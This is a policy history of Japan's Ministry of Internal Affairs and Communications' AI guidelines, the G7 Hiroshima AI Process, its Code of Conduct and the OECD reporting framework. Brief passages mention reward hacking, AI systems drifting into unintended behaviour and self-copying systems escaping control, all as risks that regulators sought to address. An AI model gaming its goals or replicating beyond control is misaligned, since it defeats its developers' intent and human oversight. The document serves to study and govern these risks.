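# Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Hiroshima AI Process

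## The ministry and its first AI guidelines, 2016 to 2019

The responsibilities of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) include telecommunications, broadcasting and local government. It has written guidelines on artificial intelligence since 2016. In 2023 it led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. None of these documents is legally binding, which raises the questions of what they have changed and how anyone could tell.

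Such texts are usually called soft law. A government or an international body publishes rules and asks organisations to follow them, but attaches no legal penalty. MIC also works with ordinary law. For example, the plan for a fairer mobile market in a policy message printed by the ITU Association of Japan (2020) included "steadily enforcing the Telecommunications Business Act". MIC therefore acts as a regulator for mobile operators, whereas its role with AI developers from 2016 on was closer to convening a long series of discussions.

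### Why a telecommunications ministry took up AI

MIC's advisers approached AI through "AI networking", meaning AI systems connecting to the internet and then to one another. The Conference toward AI Network Society's draft *Report 2017* (2017) argued that connection enlarges both the benefits and the risks of AI and lets them spread instantly over any distance, so government should consider the network as well as the single machine. It described four stages. First one AI system works online by itself, then several systems coordinate with each other, then sensors and actuators (the parts that move things) extend the human body and brain, and finally people and AI networks live side by side throughout society. The advisers called the society they hoped would result the "Wisdom Network Society".

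The framing was convenient for the ministry, since almost anything that travels over a network is arguably a telecommunications ministry's business. It also had some substance, because a fault in one connected machine may spread to others.

Other parts of the government also worked on AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which is responsible for industry, did not issue its own guidelines on AI governance until 2022. At the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, a panel under the science and technology minister began studying AI and society in May 2016. It covered ethics, law, employment and education, among other subjects, but considered only technology that already existed or was certain to arrive soon. MIC, METI and the education and science ministry shared responsibility for AI research under a joint strategy council that the government set up in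 April 2016.

### The study group and the Takamatsu proposal

MIC's research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, ran a study group on AI networking from February to June 2016. Its members were mostly academics, including legal scholars, engineers and economists, with one or two practising lawyers. The group wrote twenty scenarios of what could go wrong with networked robots. Eight dealt with technical failures such as hacking, opacity and loss of control, and twelve with law and rights, including accidents, crime, privacy and democratic government. Its successors concluded from this work that local losses of control needed attention soon, and that an accident in one system could set off others through the network.

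The group's interim report, dated 15 April 2016, also listed eight principles for AI developers. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister and later Japan's prime minister, took the list to the G7 meeting of information and communications technology (ICT) ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. It was the first such meeting in about twenty years, according to MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* page.

MIC's one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, proposed starting discussions on a framework for developers to take into account, modelled on the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The eight principles were transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Newspapers had expected something much firmer. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the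 government would propose "basic rules" for AI research, and The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) described international rules with which developers "will have to comply".

The G7 did not adopt them. At Takamatsu the ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex on collaboration. MIC's *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* lists the AI paper with these three documents but marks it as "distributed material". By the ministry's account, Takaichi did get the other countries to agree to keep discussing AI development guidelines with help from the OECD. The result was modest, but it gave MIC a reason to continue.

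### The Conference toward AI Network Society

On 31 October 2016 MIC turned the study group into a larger standing body, the Conference toward AI Network Society. According to MIC's *Terms of Reference of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2018), its mandate was to draft guidelines for international discussion and to assess the effects and risks of AI networking through concrete scenarios of use. Each task had its own subcommittee. The head of MIC's policy institute convenes the Conference, and the institute's staff run its office. Its meetings and papers are open to the public unless the chair decides otherwise.

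By October 2018 the Conference had 43 members and four advisers. Professors and researchers formed the majority. About a quarter came from companies, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and three represented consumers or older users of technology. METI, the Cabinet Office and the privacy regulator sent observers. So the firms that would receive the guidelines helped to write them, which is normal for soft law and relevant to the drafters' concessions discussed below.

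Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the Conference toward AI Network Society, and Hitoshi Mitomo of Waseda University was vice-chair in 2018. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, led the subcommittee that drafted the development principles. MIC's *Members of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2025) still lists Sudoh as chair, with Hirano as vice-chair.

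The Conference published a report each summer. *Report 2017* contained draft guidelines for developers, *Report 2018* contained draft principles for using AI, and the 2019 report contained the finished guidelines on use.

### The 2017 draft guidelines for developers

The full title of the first product was "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions", and both "draft" and "discussions" were meant seriously. The Conference's overview of *Report 2017* (2017) gives nine principles, the eight from Takamatsu plus a new one at the top:

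1. Collaboration: developers pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.
2. Transparency: they pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the system's judgements.
3. Controllability: they pay attention to the controllability of AI systems.
4. Safety: they take care that systems do not harm life, body or property through actuators or other devices.
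5. Security: they pay attention to the security of AI systems.
6. Privacy: they take care that systems do not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: they respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. User assistance: they take care that systems support users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
9. Accountability: they try to be accountable to users and other stakeholders.

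The aim in the 2016 Takamatsu handout was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", and the handout also used "ensuring" for transparency and security. A year later the wording was weaker, and developers only had to "pay attention" to all three.

The draft applied to any AI system that could connect to a network and to everyone who developed one, including providers that offered their own systems as online services. It did not apply to work in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a properly secured sandbox (an isolated computing environment). According to an accompanying note, the transparency principle did not call for disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data.

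The controllability principle best shows how much the drafters wanted. They asked developers to try to carry out verification (checking that a system is formally consistent) and validation (checking that it is adequate in substance) beforehand. Developers should then consider, as far as the technology reasonably allows, whether a human or another trustworthy AI system could effectively supervise the system and step in. MIC's *Replies to the Main Comments on the Draft Report 2017* explains that supervision covers monitoring and warnings, and that stepping in covers stopping the system, disconnecting it from the network and repairing it.

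The same 2017 replies describe three dangers the drafters had in mind: reward hacking, in which an AI system technically meets its assigned goal while acting against its developer's intent; a system that drifts into unintended behaviour as it continues to learn in use; and a system that copies itself until nobody can control it. The Conference listed technology for supervising and stopping other AI systems among the things researchers still had to develop.

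### What critics said and what the drafters gave up

MIC consulted the public twice, from December 2016 to January 2017 on the main issues and in June and July 2017 on the draft report. The most common fear was that even voluntary principles would hold back research. The business association JANE told the ministry that innovation in AI "requires free and open environment".

The most consequential objection was to a certification scheme that MIC had floated in the first consultation paper. An independent expert body would have assessed AI systems against the principles, using information that developers volunteered, and certified those that conformed. Commenters replied that this would discourage development. According to MIC's *Replies to the Main Comments on the Issues Identified*, the drafters deleted the idea to avoid the impression that they were planning compulsory public certification.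 As proposed, however, the scheme was voluntary, and it was the only proposal under which someone other than the developer would have judged whether a system met the principles. The drafters also declined to list approved examples in the guidelines, because good practice would differ by field and change quickly, and left model practices to standards bodies.

Another commenter doubted that developers could guarantee a safe way to stop an AI system, and suggested a principle about socially acceptable risk instead. The drafters answered that none of the principles was a fixed standard to meet. They said a developer should attend to controllability as far as the technology permits, then explain what it did, including the limits of its control. This makes the principle very hard to violate, because a developer whose system nobody can reliably stop still complies if it has made a reasonable effort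 and explained the problem.

The drafters refused to exempt researchers as a group, since research and development now overlap, but they added secured sandboxes to the excluded spaces so that work in the cloud could qualify. They kept artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, within the definition and added a sentence inviting further debate about it. Critics, including a minority within the Conference, thought general AI too remote to matter and feared for the freedom of research. The majority replied that experts disagreed about the timing and that the line between narrow and general systems was blurry. As evidence of the disagreement, they pointed to a 2016 White House report that cited both an expert consensus that general AI was at least decades away and a finding that half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent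 or more.

### From developers to users

One commenter had pointed out that developers cannot contain every risk alone. The drafters agreed, partly because a system that learns in use may behave differently after its release. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (9 August 2019) presents the resulting AI Utilization Guidelines.

The new guidelines group people by what they do with AI. "Users" include AI service providers, which offer AI to others as a business; business users, which apply it in their own work; and consumers. Data providers form a separate group. Duties depend on a party's role and its technical control over the system. A firm that uses AI without operating the system need not take as much care as one that does, but it should promptly ask the developer or provider to act when something goes wrong. A consumer who runs a system personally may have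 to take as much care as a developer.

| 2017 draft, for developers | 2019 guidelines, mainly for providers and users |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Collaboration |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Controllability | No separate principle; human intervention comes under proper utilization |
| Safety | Safety |
| Security | Security |
| Privacy | Privacy |
| Ethics, including bias in training data | Human dignity and individual autonomy; fairness |
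| User assistance | No separate principle |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| None | Proper utilization |
| None | Data quality |

Dropping controllability as a heading makes sense for the new audience, since a bank that rents an AI service cannot redesign it but can decide when a person should overrule it. As an example of human intervention in self-driving cars, the Conference said that the parties should share the conditions under which control passes from the AI system to a human.

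The 2019 text is also more practical. The Conference matched each principle to the stages at which it matters, from collecting data to daily operation. Its example of a system that judges from camera images whether someone may commit a crime includes advice to gather representative data, not to target residents of particular areas, and to keep personal impressions out of the labels. The Conference admitted, too, that the principles pull against each other. Keeping more logs makes a system easier to examine afterwards but costs more and creates new worries about privacy and security. Removing bias or making a model explainable may reduce its accuracy. It left each organisation to strike the balance. (MIC and METI merged the 2017 and 2019 guidelines, along with METI's, into one document in 2024.)

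### The Cabinet Office's Social Principles

The government released the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019, a little over four months before the Utilization Guidelines appeared. A council under the government's AI strategy meeting had drawn them up, with the Cabinet Office in charge. The seven principles are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation.

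The Social Principles are for society as a whole, and above all for legislators and government bodies. A separate part, outlined in Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, covers principles for research, development and use. In that part, the government encouraged AI developers and businesses to set their own rules and hold themselves to them. MIC's Conference offered its Utilization Guidelines as a reference for companies doing so.

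While the Social Principles were under discussion, the AI company Preferred Networks (2018) had argued that people were using "AI" for several technologies with different risks. A principle written for one, it said, could destroy benefits or hide real dangers when applied to another. It wanted experts in statistical machine learning to lead any discussion of that branch. MIC had chosen a broad definition to avoid tying its guidelines to one technique, so more careful drafting would not have settled this disagreement about method.

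### How much reached the OECD

The OECD adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019, with the support of its 36 member countries and six partners. In *Comments on the Draft AI Guidelines for Business and Responses to Them* (2024), MIC and METI state that Japan led discussion of AI ahead of the rest of the world, and cite Takamatsu and the Social Principles as evidence.

MIC and the OECD were in frequent contact. Hirano and a colleague presented the Conference's work at an OECD forum in November 2016. Senior OECD figures took part in MIC's symposium in Tokyo the following March, one of them by video, and MIC reported on it to the OECD's digital economy committee in May 2017. The two organisations then planned a joint symposium in Paris for October. The Conference wrote that delegates and OECD staff supported further work on guidelines. These accounts all come from the Japanese side. They are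 evidence that MIC helped to put the subject on the agenda, but they do not establish who supplied the wording of the text, which an expert group at the OECD prepared in four meetings from September 2018.

Comparing the texts does not show whether MIC's draft influenced the OECD principles either. The OECD's five principles are inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Most of these have counterparts in MIC's 2017 draft, but also in what American engineers, the European Parliament and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, were publishing in the same period. Collaboration between networked systems, the principle most particular to MIC, is not among the OECD's five, and neither controllability nor user assistance has its own heading. If MIC's draft influenced the OECD's wording,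 it did so on points that were already widely agreed. The finished Utilization Guidelines came too late to have shaped the OECD text, although the Conference had published a draft of its utilization principles in July 2018.

In June 2019 the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Takaichi had asked in 2016 for an international text on the OECD model, and now both the OECD and the G20 had one. In August the Conference concluded that "consensus on AI principles is being reached" and that the discussion would turn to putting them into practice.

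## The Hiroshima AI Process: how its principles and code were agreed and spread

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments had to work out what the 2019 principles meant for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. In January 2023 Japan took over the rotating presidency of the G7, which consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. The presidency gave MIC another chance to get an international text for AI developers agreed, as Takaichi had tried to do in 2016.

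### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. Three Japanese ministers chaired the meeting, including Takeaki Matsumoto of MIC and Yasutoshi Nishimura of METI. The Spokesman-Review reported that the ministers agreed on five principles for new technologies: the rule of law, respect for human rights, due process, democracy and making use of opportunities for innovation.

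Those principles are too general to guide anyone who builds an AI system. The ministers' action plan on "interoperability" mattered more. Interoperability here means that a company can satisfy several countries' rules with much the same work. According to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, the ministers accepted that G7 members' frameworks might differ and looked to technical standards, shared tools and international organisations to connect them. They also saw an urgent need to take stock of generative AI. *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure, standards*, published by Digital Watch, reports that they preferred "agile, more distributed, and multistakeholder governance". This approach suited the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which had been convening companies and professors since 2016.

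Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima Summit of 19 to 21 May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to start the Hiroshima AI Process. A working group would discuss generative AI by the end of the year, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative of governments and experts. The leaders suggested that it cover copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. MIC led the work for Japan, and Yoichi Iida, one of its senior officials for international affairs, chaired the working group.

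### Seven months of drafting

The OECD's staff began by sending G7 members a questionnaire. The resulting report, *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, identified disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a leading threat, with infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy as the other major near-term risks. The survey recorded what a handful of governments worried about in mid-2023, not how often these harms occurred.

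The G7 ministers received the report at an online meeting on 7 September 2023. In their statement that day, they backed three further pieces of work: principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced systems, and joint projects to develop tools and good practice.

Matsumoto was still minister that day, but he left office six days later in a cabinet reshuffle. His successor, Junji Suzuki, was minister when the G7 adopted the Code of Conduct and completed the texts. Matsumoto returned on 14 December and stayed until October 2024. He deserves credit for the start of the process and for part of its later spread.

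Japan had two other channels for discussing AI alongside the G7 talks. In October 2023 it hosted the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, where the government could discuss the process with companies, academics and campaigners from outside the G7. Japan and the EU also talked about AI through their Digital Partnership, a cooperation agreement they launched in May 2022.

In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles for developers and the Code of Conduct. They also told ministers to finish the wider package by the end of the year and to consult governments, academia, civil society and business, including in developing economies. Because the leaders published the Code that same day, the consultation could do more to spread it than to shape its content.

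The digital ministers approved the Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it a few days later. The framework contains the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and the joint projects. The G7's December statement shows that the ministers had already published some of these parts. The main addition was a version of the Guiding Principles for all AI actors, meaning anyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI systems.

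### The Code of Conduct and the Guiding Principles

The Code is a single list of eleven actions, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Actions, with their numbers in the Code |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before release. 2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. |
| Openness | 3. Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do and on suitable and unsuitable uses. 4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, academia and civil society. 5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management. |
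| Protection and authenticity | 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. 7. Where technically feasible, help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks. |
| Research and public benefit | 8. Give priority to research on reducing risks. 9. Give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education. |
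| Standards and data | 10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them. 11. Take suitable measures over input data and protect personal data and intellectual property. |

The Guiding Principles for developers and the Code have the same eleven headings. The Principles briefly explain each one, and the Code adds instructions on how to carry it out. Neither text sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, above which a system counts as advanced, so a company with a borderline system can decide for itself whether the Code applies.

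The version for all AI actors extends the eleven principles to deployers and users, as far as each one fits their role. It also adds a twelfth, on trustworthy and responsible use, under which organisations should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, including their understanding of how AI can spread disinformation. They should also share information about new risks. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, can train its staff and report faults, even though it cannot test the underlying model as the developer can.

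In their statement of 1 December 2023, the G7 ministers encouraged all AI actors to follow the Principles as appropriate. They asked more of developers of advanced AI systems, calling on them to commit to the Code.

Each jurisdiction may implement the Code's actions in its own way, and organisations are to follow them while governments work on more lasting or detailed rules. The European Union could therefore support the Code while completing a binding AI Act, and Japan could support it without planning any penalties.

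### What the Code requires before a release

The Code covers testing, under action 1, at greater length than any other subject. Developers should combine several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both their own staff and independent outsiders should run tests in secure environments at several points in a system's life, especially before release. Developers should also keep records that let people trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system.

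There is a list of risks to examine, "as appropriate". It includes:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could harm a whole city or a whole field of activity

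The top of this list resembles the voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies gave the White House in July 2023, which also covered weapons, hacking and self-replication. Governments in the OECD's survey instead put disinformation, copyright and privacy first. MIC's drafters had worried about self-copying systems in 2017, but the American commitments are the more likely immediate source.

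Under the Code, developers should make sure that their systems pose no unreasonable risks, but the G7 did not define "unreasonable", name a test, set a failing score or settle how independent an outside tester must be. It also gave no one the authority to delay a release. For example, a developer might find before release that its model gives slightly better advice on making a pathogen than a search engine does. It could add a filter, test again, find that the filter usually works and release the model. A rival with the same result could decide not to release, and both would have followed the Code.

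The Code is still much more specific than MIC's 2017 draft, under which developers only had to pay attention to controllability. Under the Code, an outsider can at least ask whether a company used external testers and which of the listed risks it examined.

### Italy, Canada and France take over

G7 initiatives often fade when the presidency moves on, since each host has its own priorities. This one has survived three changes of chair. In its timeline, CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts endorsements at G7 meetings under Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. (CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an advocacy group that has itself joined the process as a partner.)

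Italy's main contribution was to advance the Reporting Framework, through which companies report on the Code. In October 2024 the G7's digital ministers discussed the results of a trial, and the OECD opened the framework in February 2025.

Under Canada's G7 presidency, the emphasis moved to growth. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the leaders mentioned the Friends Group, the countries that support the process, as one means of helping developing countries build AI capacity, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*. In December the digital ministers met in Montréal to advance "economic competitiveness and prosperity", according to their G7 declaration (2025). Noriko Horiuchi, the vice minister who represented MIC, urged them to keep promoting the Hiroshima process. According to MIC's *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting*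 (2025), the process appeared in the outcome mainly as a basis for toolkits to help small firms adopt reliable AI.

The G7 ministers gave the process a larger place in the declaration they adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026. They commended the revised Reporting Framework, recognised it as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together, and welcomed the growth of the Friends Group. Their strongest praise was for the reporting system, and they did not mention the Code by name. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) gives Japan slightly more credit, because it describes the Hiroshima AI Process as a whole, rather than the Reporting Framework, as the platform that ministers recognised, though the difference is small.

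The United States takes the presidency in 2027.

### The Friends Group and its Action Plan

Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 to win support beyond the G7. The Partners Community, for companies, international bodies and other organisations, followed in February 2025.

| Date | Friends Group | Partners Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 countries and regions | Not yet founded |
| February 2025 | 54 countries and the EU | 16 |
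| October 2025 | 57 countries and the EU | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 countries and region | 38 |
| August 2026 (Friends) and October 2026 (Partners) | 69 countries and the EU | 52 |

The Friends Group has grown, but 37 of the 57 countries in MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) belonged to the OECD, which then had 38 members. The other twenty included India, Indonesia, Viet Nam and the United Arab Emirates. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African countries. The Partners' Community included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

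MIC describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. A government can join without passing a law, adopting the Code in its own policy or persuading a single company to follow it. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, nevertheless presents the group as evidence that implementation of the principles and the Code is expanding beyond the G7. Membership shows diplomatic support, but showing implementation would require evidence from companies or national policies.

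The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Of its 66 members, 34 attended, nine of them at ministerial level, along with 32 partner organisations, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). In a message to the meeting, Takaichi, by then prime minister, traced the process back to her 2016 proposal (Takaichi, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

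The meeting produced the Friends Group's Action Plan 2026, which contains voluntary actions for the following year on AI governance and "social deployment" (putting AI to use in society). Members discussed these areas for about three hours before MIC's parliamentary vice-minister announced the plan. The co-hosts made two of the more concrete announcements in Tokyo. The OECD started a pilot of the revised Reporting Framework, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in developing countries.

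### The statement on frontier AI of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss the security of "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones. France issued a chair's statement, which is the presidency's report of the discussion. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in a Japanese online newspaper, describes the statement in detail, based on MIC's provisional translation.

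In the statement, the ministers took the Hiroshima AI Process and their own May declaration as the basis for exploring closer cooperation. They also included the Reporting Framework in the existing work they wanted to use, alongside work by international standards bodies, an OECD working party and an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They discussed steps that providers could take at every stage of development, including before release, which is also the subject of action 1 of the Code.

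In May the ministers had written about design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse. In October they added a concern about unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, a danger MIC's advisers had raised in 2016. They also called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

They did not create anything new. One option was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when AI developments are serious, fast and spread across several fields. The G7 currently handles that work through separate digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy channels, so MIC would have to share such a group with other Japanese ministries. Hisayuki Fujii, the MIC minister, told the meeting that the Hiroshima process should respond quickly to new risks.

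### How well the criticisms hold up

The easiest criticism of the Code to support is that its wording is vague, as the pathogen example shows. In its defence, seven countries with different legal systems had about five months between the Hiroshima Summit and the October statement, and a detailed test written in 2023 might have been out of date within a year. That explains why the G7 left numbers out of the Code, but not why nobody has the job of adding them later. A standards body could maintain and update detailed tests, and action 10 encourages developers to use standards but does not require any particular one.

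The Code also covers harmful bias and discrimination in general, which can be read to include discrimination against women, but it does not mention gender specifically. Testers find differences only between the groups they compare, so a company could check a recruitment system for racial bias, never compare its results for men and women, and still reasonably describe itself as following action 1.

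China was not part of the process because it is not in the G7, where the framework was negotiated. It was also not on the Friends Group's membership list of October 2025. The ministers of 2023 presented the framework as proof that democracies could lead on AI, which was unlikely to encourage China to join. Japan does work with China elsewhere. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, both were among the 123 co-sponsors of a United Nations resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024. That resolution does not replace the Code, because it has no comparable list of actions for developers. A Chinese company could follow the Code voluntarily, but the Chinese government did not help write it and has not endorsed it. This is a serious gap because the Code addresses risks that cross borders.

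The doubt about interoperability matters because interoperability was the goal the ministers set at Takasaki. The Code gives governments and companies a common list of subjects, which has some value because two regulators who both ask about red-teaming can compare the answers. But no G7 member has to accept compliance with the Code as compliance with its own law, so a developer that follows all eleven actions must still check separately what the EU's AI Act requires. In the Paris declaration, three years after Takasaki, the G7 ministers were still planning talks on "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks".

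## How companies report on the code, and what the reports show

Companies can describe what they do about the Code of Conduct by answering the OECD's questionnaire, the Reporting Framework. The OECD publishes their answers. These reports are the most direct public evidence of whether companies follow the Code, but the companies write every answer themselves, and nobody inspects them for compliance.

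### From the pilot to the questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7's ministers committed to finding a way to monitor the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society, and piloted it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. According to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries took part. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and none of the organisations came from France or Italy. The participants ranged from developers of advanced AI to firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

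Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if its country belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. The word "advanced" excludes very little, because the OECD's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The organisations that have reported include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed twice.

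The rule about countries excludes more organisations. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 13 members of the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had endorsed the process but whose organisations could not report. The position of three EU countries among the 13 was unclear.

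The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven parts.

| Part | Questions | Example of what a company has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it tests whether a model is fit to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
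| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | What it spends effort on, from bias to interpretability |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports training in digital literacy |

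A company must answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work. They then publish the whole report. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers.

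The same rules allow the OECD to remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting against its own report. The staff do not look for either, so a journalist, a regulator or a former employee would have to find the problem first.

### A question about measuring risk

Companies had a lot of room in how they answered. In one question in the first part, for example, the OECD asked whether they used quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, "and if yes, with what caveats?" Companies also had to say in the same box whether a wide range of people could report vulnerabilities to them and whether they rewarded anyone for doing so.

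A useful answer on metrics would name a test, give the model's score, state the score at which the company would hold back a release, and admit what the test misses. But a company could instead write that it combines benchmark scores with expert judgement, that benchmarks cannot capture every risk, and that it welcomes reports from the public and pays for some of them. That would answer every part of the question, and the OECD would publish it, but an outsider could check almost nothing in it.

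The developers of the largest models usually had more information than they put on the form. Bogen and colleagues found that some of them wrote at length about their procedures but relied on policy documents and system cards (a developer's own account of a model and its tests), and were vague about how the policies worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Small developers tended to answer on the form itself. Many of these gave detailed answers about risk assessment and testing, which they were good at, but said little about who in the firm was responsible for what. A few included some advertising.

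A report's length is a poor guide to its contents. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Anthropic's report has 10 pages, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. The shortest, at 9 pages, came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, which used it to describe how it advises clients. A reader who compares the consultancy's answer about metrics with a model developer's is therefore comparing a method of giving advice with tests of a model.

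The most concrete answers also describe different kinds of practice. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. In the 2026 round, one micro-enterprise reported that it checks which other tools and services each AI tool can reach and what the AI tool could do without a person acting. Both practices make sense for the organisations concerned, but they do not produce numbers that can be compared.

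### What the first reports contained

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), covers 20 submissions. Some later OECD pages list 25, including five published after the paper. Many companies reported red-teaming and using AI tools to test other AI systems. The OECD found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar technical markers were still rare and mostly in trials at larger firms. Companies also dealt with governments and universities more than with civil society.

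These findings summarize what companies chose to write. They are evidence that it has become normal for developers to report red-teaming, but the OECD did not test whether the exercises were done well.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports. They read the 24 that organisations had filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on or study AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. Thirteen of the organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. A company can change or delete a linked page, so someone reading a 2025 report a year later may not find what it originally referred to.

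The reports also contained few numbers. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were still piloting, which is arguably the most damaging finding for anyone who wants to know whether the Code has changed conduct.

Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so companies could confirm that they had a privacy policy, for example, without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

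About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample probably overstates how well known the framework is. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. These ties are not much of a worry, because the findings are quite unflattering to large developers.

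### Why companies want to keep it flexible

The best evidence on companies' motives is *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025). In April and May 2025, they interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the people who had drafted the answers. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American. Anthropic and the small firms did not take part.

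The interviewees were writing for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. A company that wants to reassure corporate buyers will write something technical, whereas one writing for shareholders and job-seeking students will explain the basics. Part of the unevenness that annoyed readers therefore came from companies using the same form to address different audiences.

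Many interviewees valued the effect of reporting inside their companies, because filling in the form meant getting technical, legal and executive staff to agree on what the company actually did and who was responsible for it. The OECD heard the same from participants, and the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents this benefit as a reason to take part. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence comes from people who had just spent weeks or months on the reports, at companies that had volunteered. Nobody has compared those companies with similar ones that stayed out.

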